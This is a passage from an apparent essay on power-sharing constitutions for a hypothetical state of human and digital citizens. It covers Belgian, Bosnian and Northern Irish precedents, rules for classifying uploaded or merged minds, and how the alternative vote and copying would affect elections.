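Internal disputes are a better candidate for self-rule. Suppose two digital citizens merge, regret it and separate. They disagree about who keeps the savings and who may use a memory that only one of them originally had. Digital judges would probably understand the problem better than human ones, and could settle it at a speed that suited the parties. But if the merged mind had borrowed money from a human bank, the digital court would also have to decide which of the two now owed the debt, and would then be ruling on a claim from the other group.

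Self-rule can also leave minorities within a group exposed to that group's majority. Belgium's Community parliaments have had a separate alarm bell for ideological and philosophical minorities since the 1970s and 1980s. In December 2025, the federal cabinet approved drafts to abolish it, according to news.belgium.be's *Abrogation de la procédure de sonnette d'alarme dans les parlements des Communautés* (2025). Digital citizens who refused to edit their memories might want similar protection against a digital majority that considered editing normal.

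Energy would be partly separable if digital citizens owned their own power stations. But those stations would still use land and cooling water, and the data centres would probably still be connected to the grid for emergencies. The airport dispute shows the risk of letting one authority control the source of a nuisance while another represents the people who suffer from it. If a digital Community could license a data centre beside a human town, and a human council controlled the data centre's water supply, each could harm the other without breaking any rule.

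Even with complete control of their own schools and courts, digital minds would depend on a common parliament for electricity. They would therefore still need a share in the common government, though self-rule might leave the two groups with fewer things to argue about there.

Any list of powers would also go out of date. Belgium's six reforms took more than forty years, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, leaving too little time for slow trial and error. A constitution for digital citizens would then need a rule for subjects that nobody had foreseen. An article of the Belgian constitution would give these to the Communities and Regions, but it has never come into force because it first requires an agreed list of federal powers, so unlisted subjects remain federal. In the model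 polity, the same default would give them to a parliament with a human majority at first and a digital majority later. A court with equal numbers of human and digital judges could instead assign each new subject for a year at a time, so that an early mistake did not become permanent.

### Who governs the hardware?

Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to govern, not just monitor, any hardware that can house digital minds, partly to protect the minds. The owner of a private computer could create, imprison, torment or kill digital minds without anyone outside noticing, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that these minds may need something like child protection services. Ordinary rules about wages or working conditions might also have to apply inside computers if most work took place there.

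This conflicts with self-rule. A labour inspector in Flanders can inspect a workshop without reading the minds of the people who work there, but a digital citizen's hardware is its workplace, its home and something like its body. If a common authority can read and stop whatever runs on that hardware, the digital Community controls its own affairs only as long as the authority chooses not to interfere. Bostrom and Shulman even suggest that regulation may need to reach an AI's private thoughts, because an AI could create other minds inside its own and abuse them.

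Digital citizens might want inspections more than humans did, because many of the computers would belong to humans and the prisoners on them would be digital. But they would object to humans controlling the inspectors. In the later state, humans would instead fear a digital police force that searched every human laptop and ignored the digital camp's data centres.

One compromise would follow Brussels in separating authority over a school from authority over its building. A joint authority could govern chips, electricity and the number of minds, while the digital Community governed what those minds did. But the authority could not count the minds without inspecting the software. It could also win almost any dispute by threatening to cut the power, unless the constitution forbade it to shut down a machine running a mind without a court order.

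Alternatively, the digital Community could inspect its own machines under common standards, and the common government could step in if it failed. Belgium's constitution has a similar provision for international obligations, which lets federal authorities temporarily replace Community or Regional bodies under conditions set by law. This arrangement would respect self-rule better than the other options, but it would be weakest when the digital government was the offender. If hard-liners in that government were secretly manufacturing voters, they would be investigating themselves, and could create a million copies before anyone established that they had failed in their duty.

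A joint inspector looks more promising. Both camps could help build the memory-erasing digital inspector that Bostrom and Shulman proposed, and its source code could be public so that both could check it. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that joint construction fails if one side cannot detect a flaw that the other has hidden, and in the model polity humans would probably be the side that cannot. They propose that the less capable party design the system and the more capable party inspect it. This works only if humans can design a good enough inspector without digital help, which they may not be able to do for long.

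Even an honest inspector could reveal too much if the authorities asked it enough questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 22 well-chosen questions could identify one person among the 4 million digital citizens, and 26 could identify one among 40 million. The constitution would need to limit inspectors to a short list of questions, such as whether a machine holds an unregistered mind or keeps any mind there against its will. Adding a question should require the consent of both camps.

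Somebody would also have to enforce the findings. Bostrom and Shulman think that several groups in society should jointly control AI security forces, to prevent a coup. A board with equal numbers of human and digital members could command such a force, much as Belgium's cabinet has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, but it could deadlock while a prisoner waited. The board's rules could therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Either half might order a limited number of searches of anyone's machines each year. Both halves would have to agree before the force shut down a running mind, because a needless shutdown could kill the mind if no backup survived, which is worse than a needless invasion of privacy.

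## Deciding who belongs to which group

Mutual vetoes and reserved seats require a rule for deciding who belongs to each group. Belgium partly avoids this problem in Brussels by assigning a language to each school instead of each resident, but the model polity could not give digital citizens a veto without a rule for who may use it. The rule would be hardest to choose for citizens who are partly human and partly digital, and the choice would matter even more if humans disagreed among themselves about what digital minds are.

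### Named groups and self-chosen groups

McGarry and O'Leary distinguished corporate from liberal consociations in a 2007 article on Iraq. A corporate consociation names its groups in advance, on the assumption that groups with a common ancestry or religion are fixed, united and clearly separate. A liberal one accommodates whatever groups turn out to matter to voters, including some that split an ethnic community or draw members from several. Lijphart called the two methods predetermination and self-determination, and like McGarry and O'Leary he preferred the second. Bochsler, in *Quotas in a Liberal World*, associates the corporate model with ethnic quotas and group vetoes, and the liberal one with proportional elections, supermajorities and federal units that have no ethnic label.

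Switzerland may be an early example of liberal consociation. After a short civil war between conservative Catholics and mostly Protestant liberals, its constitution of 1848 reserved no seats for Catholics. They gained influence through their cantons, through extra weight in the second chamber and, by custom, through about two of the seven seats in government. Stojanović believes this helps explain why the religious divide has almost vanished from Swiss politics.

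Iraq has been less encouraging. Its 2005 constitution does not permanently reserve the top offices for any group, but politicians soon settled on a Kurdish president, a Shia prime minister and a Sunni speaker. Dodge (2020), in *Iraq's informal consociationalism and its problems*, links these unwritten rules to exclusion and officially tolerated corruption. A critic of liberal consociation argues in *Iraq's Constitution of 2005* that the country's troubles came partly from a lack of lasting guarantees. The two diagnoses imply different remedies, but both suggest that group identities can still shape politics when a constitution does not name the groups.

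The political scientist Allison McCulloch finds faults in both types. Corporate rules preserve the balance between groups at one moment and can make governments slow to form. Liberal rules are harder to adopt, because groups usually negotiate a settlement when they trust each other least, and each wants a guaranteed share. Digital citizens would be in that position on the day they were admitted. With 29% of the vote and no reason to trust the human majority, they would probably ask for a constitution that named them.

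### Bosnia's three peoples

In Bosnia and Herzegovina, such a constitution bars some citizens from high office. The Dayton Agreement of 1995 ended a war between Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs that had killed about 100,000 people. It made these three groups the "constituent peoples". The state presidency has one member from each group, and the House of Peoples, the upper house of parliament, has five from each. All other citizens are "Others" and can hold none of these posts.

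The Others were 3.7% of the population in the 2013 census. They have little in common except that they fit none of the constitution's other categories. They include Roma, Jews, children of mixed marriages and people who simply call themselves Bosnians. Grbavac notes in *The Discrimination of the “Others” in Bosnia and Herzegovina* that 76 people declared themselves Jedis, 63 declared themselves Martians and 27,055 refused to give any identity.

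Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, took Bosnia to the European Court of Human Rights because they could not stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples. In 2009 the Court ruled that their exclusion had no objective and reasonable justification and was therefore discrimination. Later judgments reached the same conclusion for a woman who identified only as a citizen of Bosnia, and for members of the three constituent peoples (Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs) who were excluded because of where they lived. A Serb can run for the presidency only in Republika Srpska, and a Bosniak or Croat only in the other half of the country, the Federation.

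Bosnia has still not changed the rules. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), the foreign mediators at Dayton had expected the rules to conflict with human rights. They wrote into the constitution that European human-rights law has "priority over all other law", hoping this would help phase out the ethnic privileges. But Bosnia's Constitutional Court held in 2006, and again in 2024, that this law did not have priority over the constitution itself. The court has also said that only parliament can make the necessary changes, and parliament includes the House of Peoples, whose members owe their seats to the existing rules.

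Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser from Sarajevo, then complained as a voter that the ethnic and territorial rules stopped him from voting for the candidates he preferred. In August 2023 a chamber of seven judges agreed with him by six votes to one, and called the country an "ethnocracy", as Euronews reported. The government appealed to the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which declared the case inadmissible on 25 June 2025.

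The Grand Chamber gave two reasons. First, Kovačević had abused the right to apply by making unfounded accusations against the Court's president and misleading the judges about his ethnicity. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) recounts that Sarajevo's city council website had listed him as a Croat. After the government pointed this out, he had the entry removed and sent the Court a printout with the entry blank. Second, he was not a victim in the legal sense, because he was trying to change the whole electoral system and had not shown enough direct harm to himself as a voter.

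The Court did not need the second reason to decide the case, and four of the judges said so. Vanspauwen (2025), in *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina [GC]*, thinks the Court wanted to discourage similar complaints from voters and avoid another clash with a national constitution. In Verfassungsblog's *A Fallen Curtain and Open Questions* (2025), Joseph Marko, one of Kovačević's counsel, feared that the decision could in effect overrule the earlier judgments. A reply on the same site, *Not a Curtain Drop, but an Abuse of Rights* (2025), accused him of leaving out important context.

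Marko's fear has not come true for candidates. In February 2026 the Court ruled in favour of Zlatan Begić, a member of the lower house who could not become its chair or deputy chair because he declares no ethnic affiliation. It made the same finding about the Federation's president and vice-presidents but rejected two broader complaints about the political system, according to N1's *ECHR issues four rulings on BiH* (2026). If a similar court had authority over the model polity, a citizen who was neither clearly human nor clearly digital might win the right to stand for office, but a human who wanted to vote for digital candidates might not get a hearing.

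### The Others in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's constitution is mostly liberal, since any party with enough seats gets ministries, but the bloc tests for cross-community votes are corporate. The 2022 election returned 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 Others. If everyone votes, a weighted majority needs 54 votes, including at least 15 from unionists and 14 from nationalists. As a result, 23 unionists or 22 nationalists can defeat a measure under both tests. The 18 Others count only towards the total, so they can't defeat a measure that the other 72 members support.

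Even so, the Alliance Party, which takes no side on the union, grew from six of the Assembly's 108 seats in 1998 to 17 of its 90 in 2022. It has supplied the justice minister for most of the time the Executive has sat since 2010, because each bloc preferred an Alliance minister to one from the other bloc. So corporate rules don't always freeze politics, but they do make success less valuable. Alliance could become the second-largest party and still have no claim to either of the top two posts as long as unionists and nationalists both outnumbered the Others.

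Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly have also changed their designation to affect the result of a vote. In November 2001, David Trimble needed a majority of unionist members to return as First Minister, and he lost by 29 votes to 30. Four days later, after three Alliance members had redesignated as unionists, he won by 31 to 29. They did it to rescue the institutions, and nobody thought their opinions about the union had changed. Since 2006, members have been able to change designation during a term only if they leave their party.

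A party that attracts moderates from both blocs can also make compromise harder for those who stay in the blocs. In the model polity, the guarantee against deletion has the 60 votes it needs for a weighted majority, and enough of them are human. Suppose a million human moderates, impressed by the digital moderates, start voting for them, and seven seats change hands. The guarantee still has 60 votes, but the 24 remaining human moderates are now only 37.5% of a human bloc of 64, below the required 40%, so the guarantee fails. It would also fail if those voters instead created a mixed party of seven Others. In both cases, the humans most sympathetic to digital citizens would give human hard-liners a veto by leaving the human bloc.

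### Uploads, implants and mergers

When Bosnia and Northern Ireland classify people, only their ancestry or opinions are in doubt. No state has had to classify a mind that changed from one kind into another, so the following cases are hypothetical. A law could classify citizens by their origin, by what their minds run on, or by their party.

| Citizen | By origin | By what the mind runs on | By party |
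|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded human | Human | Digital | Depends on the vote |
| Human with extensive brain implants | Human | Partly both | Depends on the vote |
| Merger of an uploaded human and an AI | Both | Digital | Depends on the vote |
| Human who votes for a digital party | Human | Human | Digital |

Suppose a retired teacher has her brain scanned and emulated, and her body dies. She remembers her pupils and still wants to see her grandchildren, so she may still feel human. But she now needs electricity to stay alive, and someone could delete her. If the law classifies people by origin, she stays in the human segment, and so would any copies she made. Once uploaded humans and their copies outnumbered the 10 million biological humans, they could control the human veto, and people who need farmland and clean air would lose the protection meant for them. If the law classifies people by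 what their minds run on, an upload meant to save her life also moves her into the digital segment. If her body survives the scan, the law has to deal with a human and a digital citizen who both remember being the same voter the day before.

Implants make the difference between human and digital citizens a matter of degree. A human might store some memories on a remote server, then use software to plan and calculate, and eventually replace damaged brain tissue piece by piece. A law could classify citizens as digital when more than half of their thinking happens outside biological tissue. But nobody knows how to measure that share, and anyone with a reason to remain classified as human would stay just below the threshold. Enforcing the rule would also require officials to examine people's brains, which would be more intrusive than anything in Bosnia.

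A mind formed by merging an uploaded human with an artificial mind resembles the child of a mixed marriage, except that it replaces both parents. If it were classed as an Other, it would lose most of the political weight that the two had before. Counting it in both segments would give it two vetoes. Making it choose one would force it to deny half of its own past. Cyprus's 1960 constitution made Armenians, Maronites and other small groups choose between the Greek and Turkish communities, and all of them chose the Greek one.

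The constitution could instead classify citizens separately for each subject. The uploaded teacher would vote with the digital citizens on deletion and backups, because the law could lead to her deletion too, but she might vote with humans on public pensions. The groups would match people's interests more closely, but people would then argue about how to classify each bill. For example, a bill on electricity for hospitals could be grouped with the subjects on which she votes with digital citizens or with those on which she votes with humans.

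### Registration, self-designation and party rules

Under *legal registration*, officials use a legal test to assign each citizen to a group and record the result. This prevents casual switching but gives great power to whoever runs the register. A government of human hard-liners could register every human with an implant as digital, which would remove sympathetic voters from the human segment. It could also leave difficult cases unregistered for years. Even honest registration punishes people who reject the categories. In South Tyrol, an Italian province with quotas for language groups, the Green politician Alexander Langer could not run for mayor of Bolzano in 1995 because he refused to declare a group.

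*Self-designation* lets people state their own group without having it checked, and in Bosnia anyone can declare any identity for an election. Grbavac describes politicians who have declared themselves Others, Croats, or Serbs depending on which post was open. In six of the Federation's ten cantons, Others make up less than 3% of the population, so they could not pass the electoral threshold even if they all voted for one list. Parties of the larger peoples end up choosing who fills nearly all the seats that the law reserves for Others.

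The model polity would be easy to exploit in this way. If 30 of the 40 human hard-liners in parliament designated themselves as digital, they would be a majority of the 59-member "digital" bloc. They could then give that bloc's consent to a law allowing deletion, even if all 29 genuine digital members opposed it. Northern Ireland's rule against switching designation during a term would not prevent this if the hard-liners designated themselves as digital on the first day.

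Voters could do the same under the equal split, in which humans and digital citizens elect 50 members each. In the later state, 10 million of the 40 million digital citizens could register as human. They would then make up half of the human electorate and could win about 25 of its seats, while the other 30 million would still elect all 50 digital members. Digital citizens would then elect about 75 members instead of 50, with the same number of voters.

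In 2021, election officials in Kosovo cancelled the mandates of Bosniak and Roma candidates after discovering that Serb voters had been used to capture seats reserved for those minorities. Grbavac suggests combining reserved seats for registered voters with South Tyrol's rule that people can change their declared group only once in ten years. That would remove most of the temptation for humans to switch groups for political gain. But a digital citizen running a thousand times as fast as a human would have to wait 10,000 subjective years to correct a mistake. Somebody could also presumably get around the rule by creating new copies, which would each be choosing a group for the first time.

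*Party-based rules* avoid the question by giving ministries and vetoes to any party or alliance of sufficient size. Nobody gains by pretending to be digital, because the constitution doesn't mention digital citizens. Uploaded humans, merged minds and humans who like digital parties can all vote as they please, and their votes count in full. The Alliance Party wants Northern Ireland to move in this direction by replacing the bloc tests with a weighted majority of the whole Assembly. No bloc there has more than 41% of the seats, so none could reach a 60% threshold alone, but in the model polity the 71 human members could.

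The threshold would need to be 72 votes to protect digital citizens at the start, and 81 to protect humans in the later state. At 81, any 20 members could block a law, which would make governing difficult. A growing digital electorate would also eventually push humans below 20 seats. Party-based rules protect a group only while it stays big enough, and copying can change a group's size within months. A group named in the constitution could instead keep a veto, used by a set share of its own members, however small the group became.

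Digital citizens would bring both unclear, changing identities, which the liberal form handles much better, and unstable numbers, which the corporate form handles better. The model polity could name the two groups only in a few protections against catastrophe, such as deletion or the loss of breathable air, and use party-based rules for everything else. Citizens could still falsely declare which group they belong to, but this would not gain a party any ministries or seats. Bosnia's experience suggests that the named protections should expire on a fixed date unless both groups renew them, because the beneficiaries may never agree to repeal them.

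### A division among humans

All of these rules assume that the deepest division is between humans and digital minds, but it might instead be between humans who believe that digital minds are conscious and deserve rights and humans who find the idea absurd. Prominent people already disagree. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in 2025 that there was "zero evidence" of consciousness in current systems. The philosopher Robert Long replied that the research Suleyman cited had found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future.

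Surveys of the public give very different impressions depending on the question. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) drew on 3,500 responses from US adults in 2021 and 2023. About one in five said yes when asked whether any existing AI was sentient. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and two-thirds chose a rating above the lowest point on the scale. People who used ChatGPT more tended to give higher ratings. A respondent who thinks there is a small chance that an AI is conscious can answer "no" to the first question and still choose a rating above the lowest in the second.

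People's views also don't fall neatly into two camps. In the survey by Anthis and colleagues, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported a ban on creating it. Some people must have supported both, or at least not opposed either, which is coherent because a person can want no such minds to exist and still want to protect any that do. The survey of 582 AI researchers mentioned earlier, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), also asked 838 members of the American public about AI with subjective experience. The public's median estimate was a 30% chance that it would exist by 2034 and a 25% chance that it never would. Both the researchers and the public were divided over what protections it should have.

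None of this shows that people would choose a party because of the issue. Oklahoma's House was almost unanimous against AI personhood, so the issue did not divide the parties there. The surveys also predate today's most capable systems and asked Americans about minds that had no votes. Opinions could harden once digital citizens started winning seats. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* warns that a campaign focused only on digital minds' rights could provoke strong opposition from human-focused factions, and that polarisation would make it harder to judge which systems have morally important interests.

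In the model polity, the conflict over the guarantee against deletion can be read as a 60 to 40 division, with the human hard-liners in the minority. A constitution that divides citizens into humans and digital minds would misdescribe that conflict. Under parallel consent, the hard-liners would exercise the veto in the name of all humans, including the moderates who disagree with them and would have no veto of their own. Under party-based rules, the hard-liners could still have protection as a large minority, but they would have to claim it for their party instead of their species.

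A division over beliefs might be less permanent than one between kinds of being. People can change their minds about consciousness, and Lijphart found that religious and ideological divisions needed power-sharing for less time than ethnic ones. If humans and digital citizens regularly belonged to the same parties, the model polity might not need separate segments. Corporate rules could hinder this change by requiring each mixed party to count its members by kind.

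But it would be harder to give each side autonomy. Dutch Catholics and Calvinists could run separate schools because neither side's schools decided whether the other side's pupils were people. If one town treated digital minds as persons and the next treated them as appliances, a digital citizen whose server moved to the second town would lose its protection against deletion because people there held a different theory of consciousness. A law shared by both towns would have to settle the basic status of digital minds, even if one side found it offensive.

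In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, Bales and Gabriel (2026) think public deliberation could produce agreement on policies even where people still disagree about consciousness. They also hope for compromises that give every side something, though they admit that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain. For example, both sides might support a 30-day wait before anyone deletes a digital mind. People who believe the mind is conscious would see the wait as a chance to save a life, and sceptics might want it to preserve evidence of fraud or to let a business recover its records. Because a vote must be either counted or not, the two sides would probably not agree on whether the mind should vote during those 30 days.

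## How vote pooling rewards moderation

The alternative vote, Horowitz's main tool, does not require anyone to decide who is human and who is digital. A candidate short of a majority seeks lower preferences from any voters who might give them. Whether this leads to compromise depends on the numbers, and in the model polity a shift of two or three percentage points can reverse the result.

### From outside votes to compromise

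Horowitz assumes that politicians mainly want to win elections. In a chapter of Lal and Larmour's *Electoral Systems in Divided Societies* (1997), he argues that a good constitution can reward moderation, even though none can make hostile groups love each other. Candidates who need votes from another segment have a reason to soften their position towards it. To win many of these votes, party leaders agree to recommend each other's candidates for lower preferences, which requires them to settle some policies together. The parties therefore begin to form a coalition before polling day.

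Horowitz contrasts vote pooling with "seat pooling". If five ethnic parties each have a fifth of the seats, any three can form a government without having sought votes outside their own groups. He thinks such coalitions usually break up over the first divisive issue.

He imagines a presidential election in Sri Lanka, which uses a form of the alternative vote. Two candidates from the Sinhalese majority expect 40% and 35% of the vote, and a candidate from the Tamil minority expects 10 to 12%. The leading Sinhalese candidate asks the Tamil candidate to recommend him as a second choice. The Tamil candidate replies that his supporters would ignore the advice unless they got something for it, so the two begin discussing policy. The other Sinhalese candidate then courts voters who dislike the deal, so the leader loses more votes than he gains if he concedes too much. Outbidding continues under the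 alternative vote, but compromise can now also win votes.

Vote pooling rewards moderation only if candidates need a majority to win. Northern Ireland's 1973 power-sharing experiment used the single transferable vote, a proportional system in which voters rank candidates. In a constituency with three seats, a candidate needs just over a quarter of the votes to win one. Horowitz thinks this made it too easy to win with one community's votes. In the model polity, digital voters could fill one of three such seats and humans the other two, without either group needing the other's votes.

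### Counting the model polity's votes

Suppose the model polity elects a president, and every voter ranks the other candidate from their own camp second. Under plurality rule, the human hard-liner wins with 40%. Under the alternative vote, the count might go as follows, with figures as percentages of the total vote.

| Candidate | First count | Second count | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hard-liner | 40 | 40 | 49 |
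| Human moderate | 31 | 31 | 51 |
| Digital moderate | 17 | 29 | Out |
| Digital hard-liner | 12 | Out | Out |

The digital hard-liner drops out first, and those 12 points go to the digital moderate, who then drops out with 29. In this example, 20 of the 29 points go to the human moderate and nine to the human hard-liner. More generally, the human moderate wins if

*x* − *y* > 9

where *x* and *y* are the points of digital votes that reach the human moderate and the human hard-liner. If every digital voter ranks both human candidates, the moderate needs more than 19 of the 29 points, or about two-thirds.

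To earn those votes, the moderate might promise a guarantee against deletion, which would drive some human voters to the hard-liner. If *c* points of them leave, the condition becomes

*x* − *y* > 9 + 2*c*

because each of those voters takes one vote from the moderate and gives it to the hard-liner. The moderate must also reach the final count, which means staying ahead of the digital moderate's 29 points. A promise that cost the human moderate three points would therefore be fatal, even if every digital voter was grateful for it.

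The counting method could also change the result in the model polity, although Horowitz says the Australian and Sri Lankan methods give the same result for his purposes. Australian officials eliminate the lowest candidate, transfer those votes and repeat, while Sri Lankan officials eliminate everyone but the top two at once. Under the Sri Lankan method, the human moderate only has to beat the digital moderate's 17 first preferences to reach the final two. A human moderate who lost nine points would still come second with 22 and could win by 51 to 49 with all the digital votes. The moderate could therefore offer digital voters much more, although this benefit would disappear if the digital camp united behind one candidate.

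### What can go wrong

Horowitz lists three conditions for vote pooling. There must be enough parties that none can count on governing alone, constituencies must contain voters from different groups, and the rules must make it worthwhile to seek votes from other groups. The count above suggests two more conditions. Voters must be willing to rank candidates from other groups, and moderates must survive the early eliminations. Each example below uses the Australian method, with the figures changed so that one condition fails.

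| Change | Human hard-liner | Human moderate | Digital moderate | Digital hard-liner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans vote in the constituency | 56 | 44 | – | – | Human hard-liner wins at once |
| 11 points move from the human moderate to the hard-liner | 51 | 20 | 17 | 12 | Human hard-liner wins at once |
| Digital voters rank no human | 40 | 31 | 17 | 12 | Human hard-liner wins 40 to 31 |
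| Three points move from the human moderate to the hard-liner | 43 | 28 | 17 | 12 | Human hard-liner wins 71 to 29 |

In the last case, the digital moderate has 29 points at the second count and the human moderate has 28, so the human moderate drops out. The table shows the result if all 28 points then go to the human hard-liner. If at least 22 of them went to the digital moderate instead, the country would have a digital president, whom human hard-liners might refuse to accept.

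A constituency with both kinds of voters does not always reward moderation either. If human opinion is the same everywhere, the human moderate can win only where digital citizens are between about 11% and 30% of the voters. Below 11%, the human hard-liner has an outright majority. Above 30%, the digital moderate overtakes and eliminates the human moderate, who is the candidate most likely to compromise. Digital citizens are 29% of voters in the model polity as a whole, which is close to the upper limit.

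### The dispute over the model

Fraenkel and Grofman (2004), in *A neo-Downsian model of the alternative vote*, analysed this problem formally by placing four parties on a line, from the radicals of one group through the two moderate parties to the radicals of the other. They first assumed that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each voter likes a party less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Under this assumption, the party that the middle voter favours would beat every other party in a two-way contest. In the model polity, that party is the human moderates.

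The alternative vote can elect radicals even when half of the voters put a moderate first. In one example, the larger group's radicals have 40 votes and its moderates 20, while the smaller group's moderates have 30 and its radicals 10. The smaller group's radicals drop out first, and their votes raise that group's moderates to 40. The larger group's moderates are now last, so they drop out too, and their votes go to their own group's radicals, who win by 60 to 40.

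In another example, most voters rank a radical party first, but a moderate wins on lower preferences from the other group's voters. *The merits of Neo-Downsian modeling of the alternative vote* (Fraenkel and Grofman 2007) changed the ranking of one voter in a hundred, and the larger group's radicals won instead.

They also found that neither radical party can win when there are four parties, preferences are single-peaked and moderates have a majority within each group. The model polity does not meet the last condition, because only 44% of human voters support the human moderates. A theorem more favourable to moderates does not apply either. *The moderating effect of instant runoff voting* (instant runoff is another name for the alternative vote) proves that an extreme candidate cannot beat a moderate if voters lie symmetrically along a line and not too many are near its ends. But the model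 polity is lopsided, and 52% of its voters support hard-liners.

The alternative vote may also produce alliances between opposing hard-liners. Suppose the digital hard-liner's supporters rank the human hard-liner second to punish the human moderate for breaking a promise. Their 12 points would lift the human hard-liner to 52, enough to win. Fraenkel and Grofman point out that an alliance between the moderates of both groups gives the radicals of both a reason to unite against them. Fijian hard-liners did something similar in 1999, when they ranked a mainly Indian-backed party above the government they wanted to remove.

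Horowitz (2004), in *The alternative vote and interethnic moderation*, replied that the critics' model relied on "extreme assumptions" unlike the behaviour of real parties and voters. Much of the disagreement is about voters' second choices. Fraenkel and Grofman call preferences "severe" when moderate voters rank their own group's radicals second, and "mild" when they rank the other group's moderates second. By their account, Horowitz considers mild preferences realistic and expects voters to act strategically. In the 40-20-30-10 example, he thinks the smaller group's moderate voters would act to stop the radicals they fear most.

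Fraenkel and Grofman answer that mild preferences would not help those voters, because their own candidate is in the final count and so their second choices are never counted. Some of the smaller group would have to desert a strong moderate of their own to keep the other group's moderate in the race, and they would need an accurate forecast of everyone's rankings to know this. Fraenkel and Grofman also cite the first two Assembly elections after Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement, in which most transferred votes stayed within the unionist or nationalist bloc.

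They point out that Horowitz once considered forcing voters to give second or third preferences, which suggests that he did not always expect mild voters. In the model polity, compulsion would make more ballots complete, but not necessarily moderate. If digital voters distrusted both human candidates and ranked them at random, each candidate would get 14.5 points and the hard-liner would win.

Horowitz continued the debate in *Where have all the parties gone?* (2007). His critics seem right that nothing in the alternative vote guarantees a moderate winner. But their own model gives some support to the advice they quote from him, that divided societies should "follow the odds". With four or fewer parties on a single line, the alternative vote is at least as likely as plurality voting to choose the middle voter's party. It may therefore be a sensible replacement for plurality voting, even though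 it cannot create the moderate voters that Horowitz's argument needs.

### Constituencies for voters without a location

A presidential election can treat the whole country as one constituency, but a parliament elected by the alternative vote needs many. Horowitz recommends drawing their boundaries to mix the groups. No source consulted here explains how to do this for voters who have no fixed location, so what follows is reasoning from the model polity. Suppose it replaces proportional representation with 100 constituencies of 100,000 humans each and must distribute its 4 million digital citizens among them.

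The country could register digital voters where their hardware is, but data centres cluster where power is cheap, so many constituencies might have no digital voters. If all 4 million were registered in 29 of the 100 constituencies, human hard-liners could win the other 71 seats with 56% of the vote in each, compared with 40 seats under proportional representation. A company could also change the result in a constituency by moving the minds it hosts to a data centre in another constituency before the election.

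Letting digital citizens choose a constituency would help their parties instead. The parties could send just over 100,000 digital voters to each of 39 constituencies, outnumber the humans there, and win ten more seats than the digital share of the population would give them.

A lottery would mix the voters better. Officials could assign about 40,000 digital citizens to each constituency and let both camps check the draw. If all the digital votes eventually went to the human moderate, that candidate would win wherever the moderates had more than 40% of local human voters. Under the Sri Lankan count, 30% would be enough. The state would have to assign each new copy to a constituency by a separate draw, because a digital citizen could otherwise make 70,000 copies in one constituency and give it a digital majority.

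Even an honest lottery would leave digital citizens with few seats or none, since they would be a minority everywhere. Horowitz accepts this kind of result because he thinks influence over the winners is worth more to a minority than seats of its own. The lottery would also soon stop working, because digital citizens could displace their human allies by becoming slightly more numerous. If the digital population grew by about 370,000 and human opinion stayed the same, the digital moderate would overtake the human moderate in an average constituency.

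Horowitz's *Conciliatory Institutions and Constitutional Processes in Post-Conflict States* describes another tool, which avoids early elimination by reserving seats for candidates of each group but letting everyone vote for all of them. Fiji filled 25 of its 52 seats in a similar way after 1970, as Lal and Larmour explain. In the model polity, only humans could run for a human seat, so the moderate would face the hard-liner directly, and digital voters would decide between them. The same rule would let human voters choose the digital members. It would probably favour digital moderates, but digital citizens could reasonably ask whether those members represented them.

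The state could also decide more questions by national referendum. Stojanović argues that referendums, in which all of Switzerland votes as one constituency, have helped to create a common Swiss people. But if every vote in the model polity divided humans from digital minds, the larger group would win every referendum.

### Copies that vote together

Fraenkel and Grofman doubt that enough voters could coordinate to save the other group's moderate. Digital citizens might find it much easier. Suppose the human moderate has lost five points to the hard-liner and is down to 26, against a combined digital vote of 29. If slightly more than 1.5 points' worth of digital voters, about 210,000 people, rank the human moderate first, the digital candidate is eliminated instead. The remaining digital votes can then elect the human moderate. A party of copies could arrange this overnight, and it wouldn't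 need an exact number because extra voters would do no harm.

Exact coordination could also help a party choose its opponent. Suppose that after the first transfer the digital candidate has 36 percent of the vote, the human moderate 33 percent and the human hard-liner 31 percent. Normally the hard-liner drops out, and the moderate wins with the hard-liner's votes. But if digital voters making up 2.5 percent of the total rank the hard-liner first instead, the moderate drops out. The digital candidate then faces the hard-liner and wins if most of the moderate's voters find the hard-liner worse. Moving less than 2 percent of the vote would not change the result, and moving more than 3 percent would leave the digital candidate last. In a constituency of 140,000 voters, the party would therefore have to move more than 2,800 voters but fewer than 4,200. A party of copies could coordinate this precisely,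 which human campaigns could rarely do, but it would still need to predict the human vote to within a percentage point.

Copying would also change whom candidates bargain with. Horowitz hopes to create floating voters, whom politicians have to keep satisfied one by one. If a single mind had just over 1.4 million loyal copies, it would control about ten of the 29 digital points. It could give those points to the human hard-liner and defeat the human moderate, even if every other digital voter supported the moderate. Candidates would then negotiate with that mind and could ignore most other digital citizens. Making copies share one vote would prevent this. A secret ballot would help less, because loyal copies might vote as planned without anyone checking.

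### When human votes stop mattering

In the later state, digital moderates have 47 points, digital hard-liners 33, human hard-liners 11 and human moderates nine. Once both human candidates drop out, the digital moderate wins by 47 to 33 if human voters refuse to rank a digital candidate. If they all rank one, the digital hard-liner needs more than 17 of their 20 points to win. Humans are unlikely to gain many concessions by threatening to elect the hard-liner, the candidate they fear most.

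Once the digital moderates pass 50%, human preferences have no effect. The moderates would need to gain only four points from the digital hard-liners to get there. If their share of the digital vote stayed constant, they would also pass 50% when the digital electorate reached about 58 million, which would happen in the fourth year if it doubled annually.

If digital minds can copy themselves, vote pooling protects humans much less than a veto does. O'Leary has objected that vote pooling favours the largest group, whose politicians need fewer votes from outside it. Copying would make this worse for humans, because with each election human politicians would need more digital votes and digital politicians would need fewer human ones.

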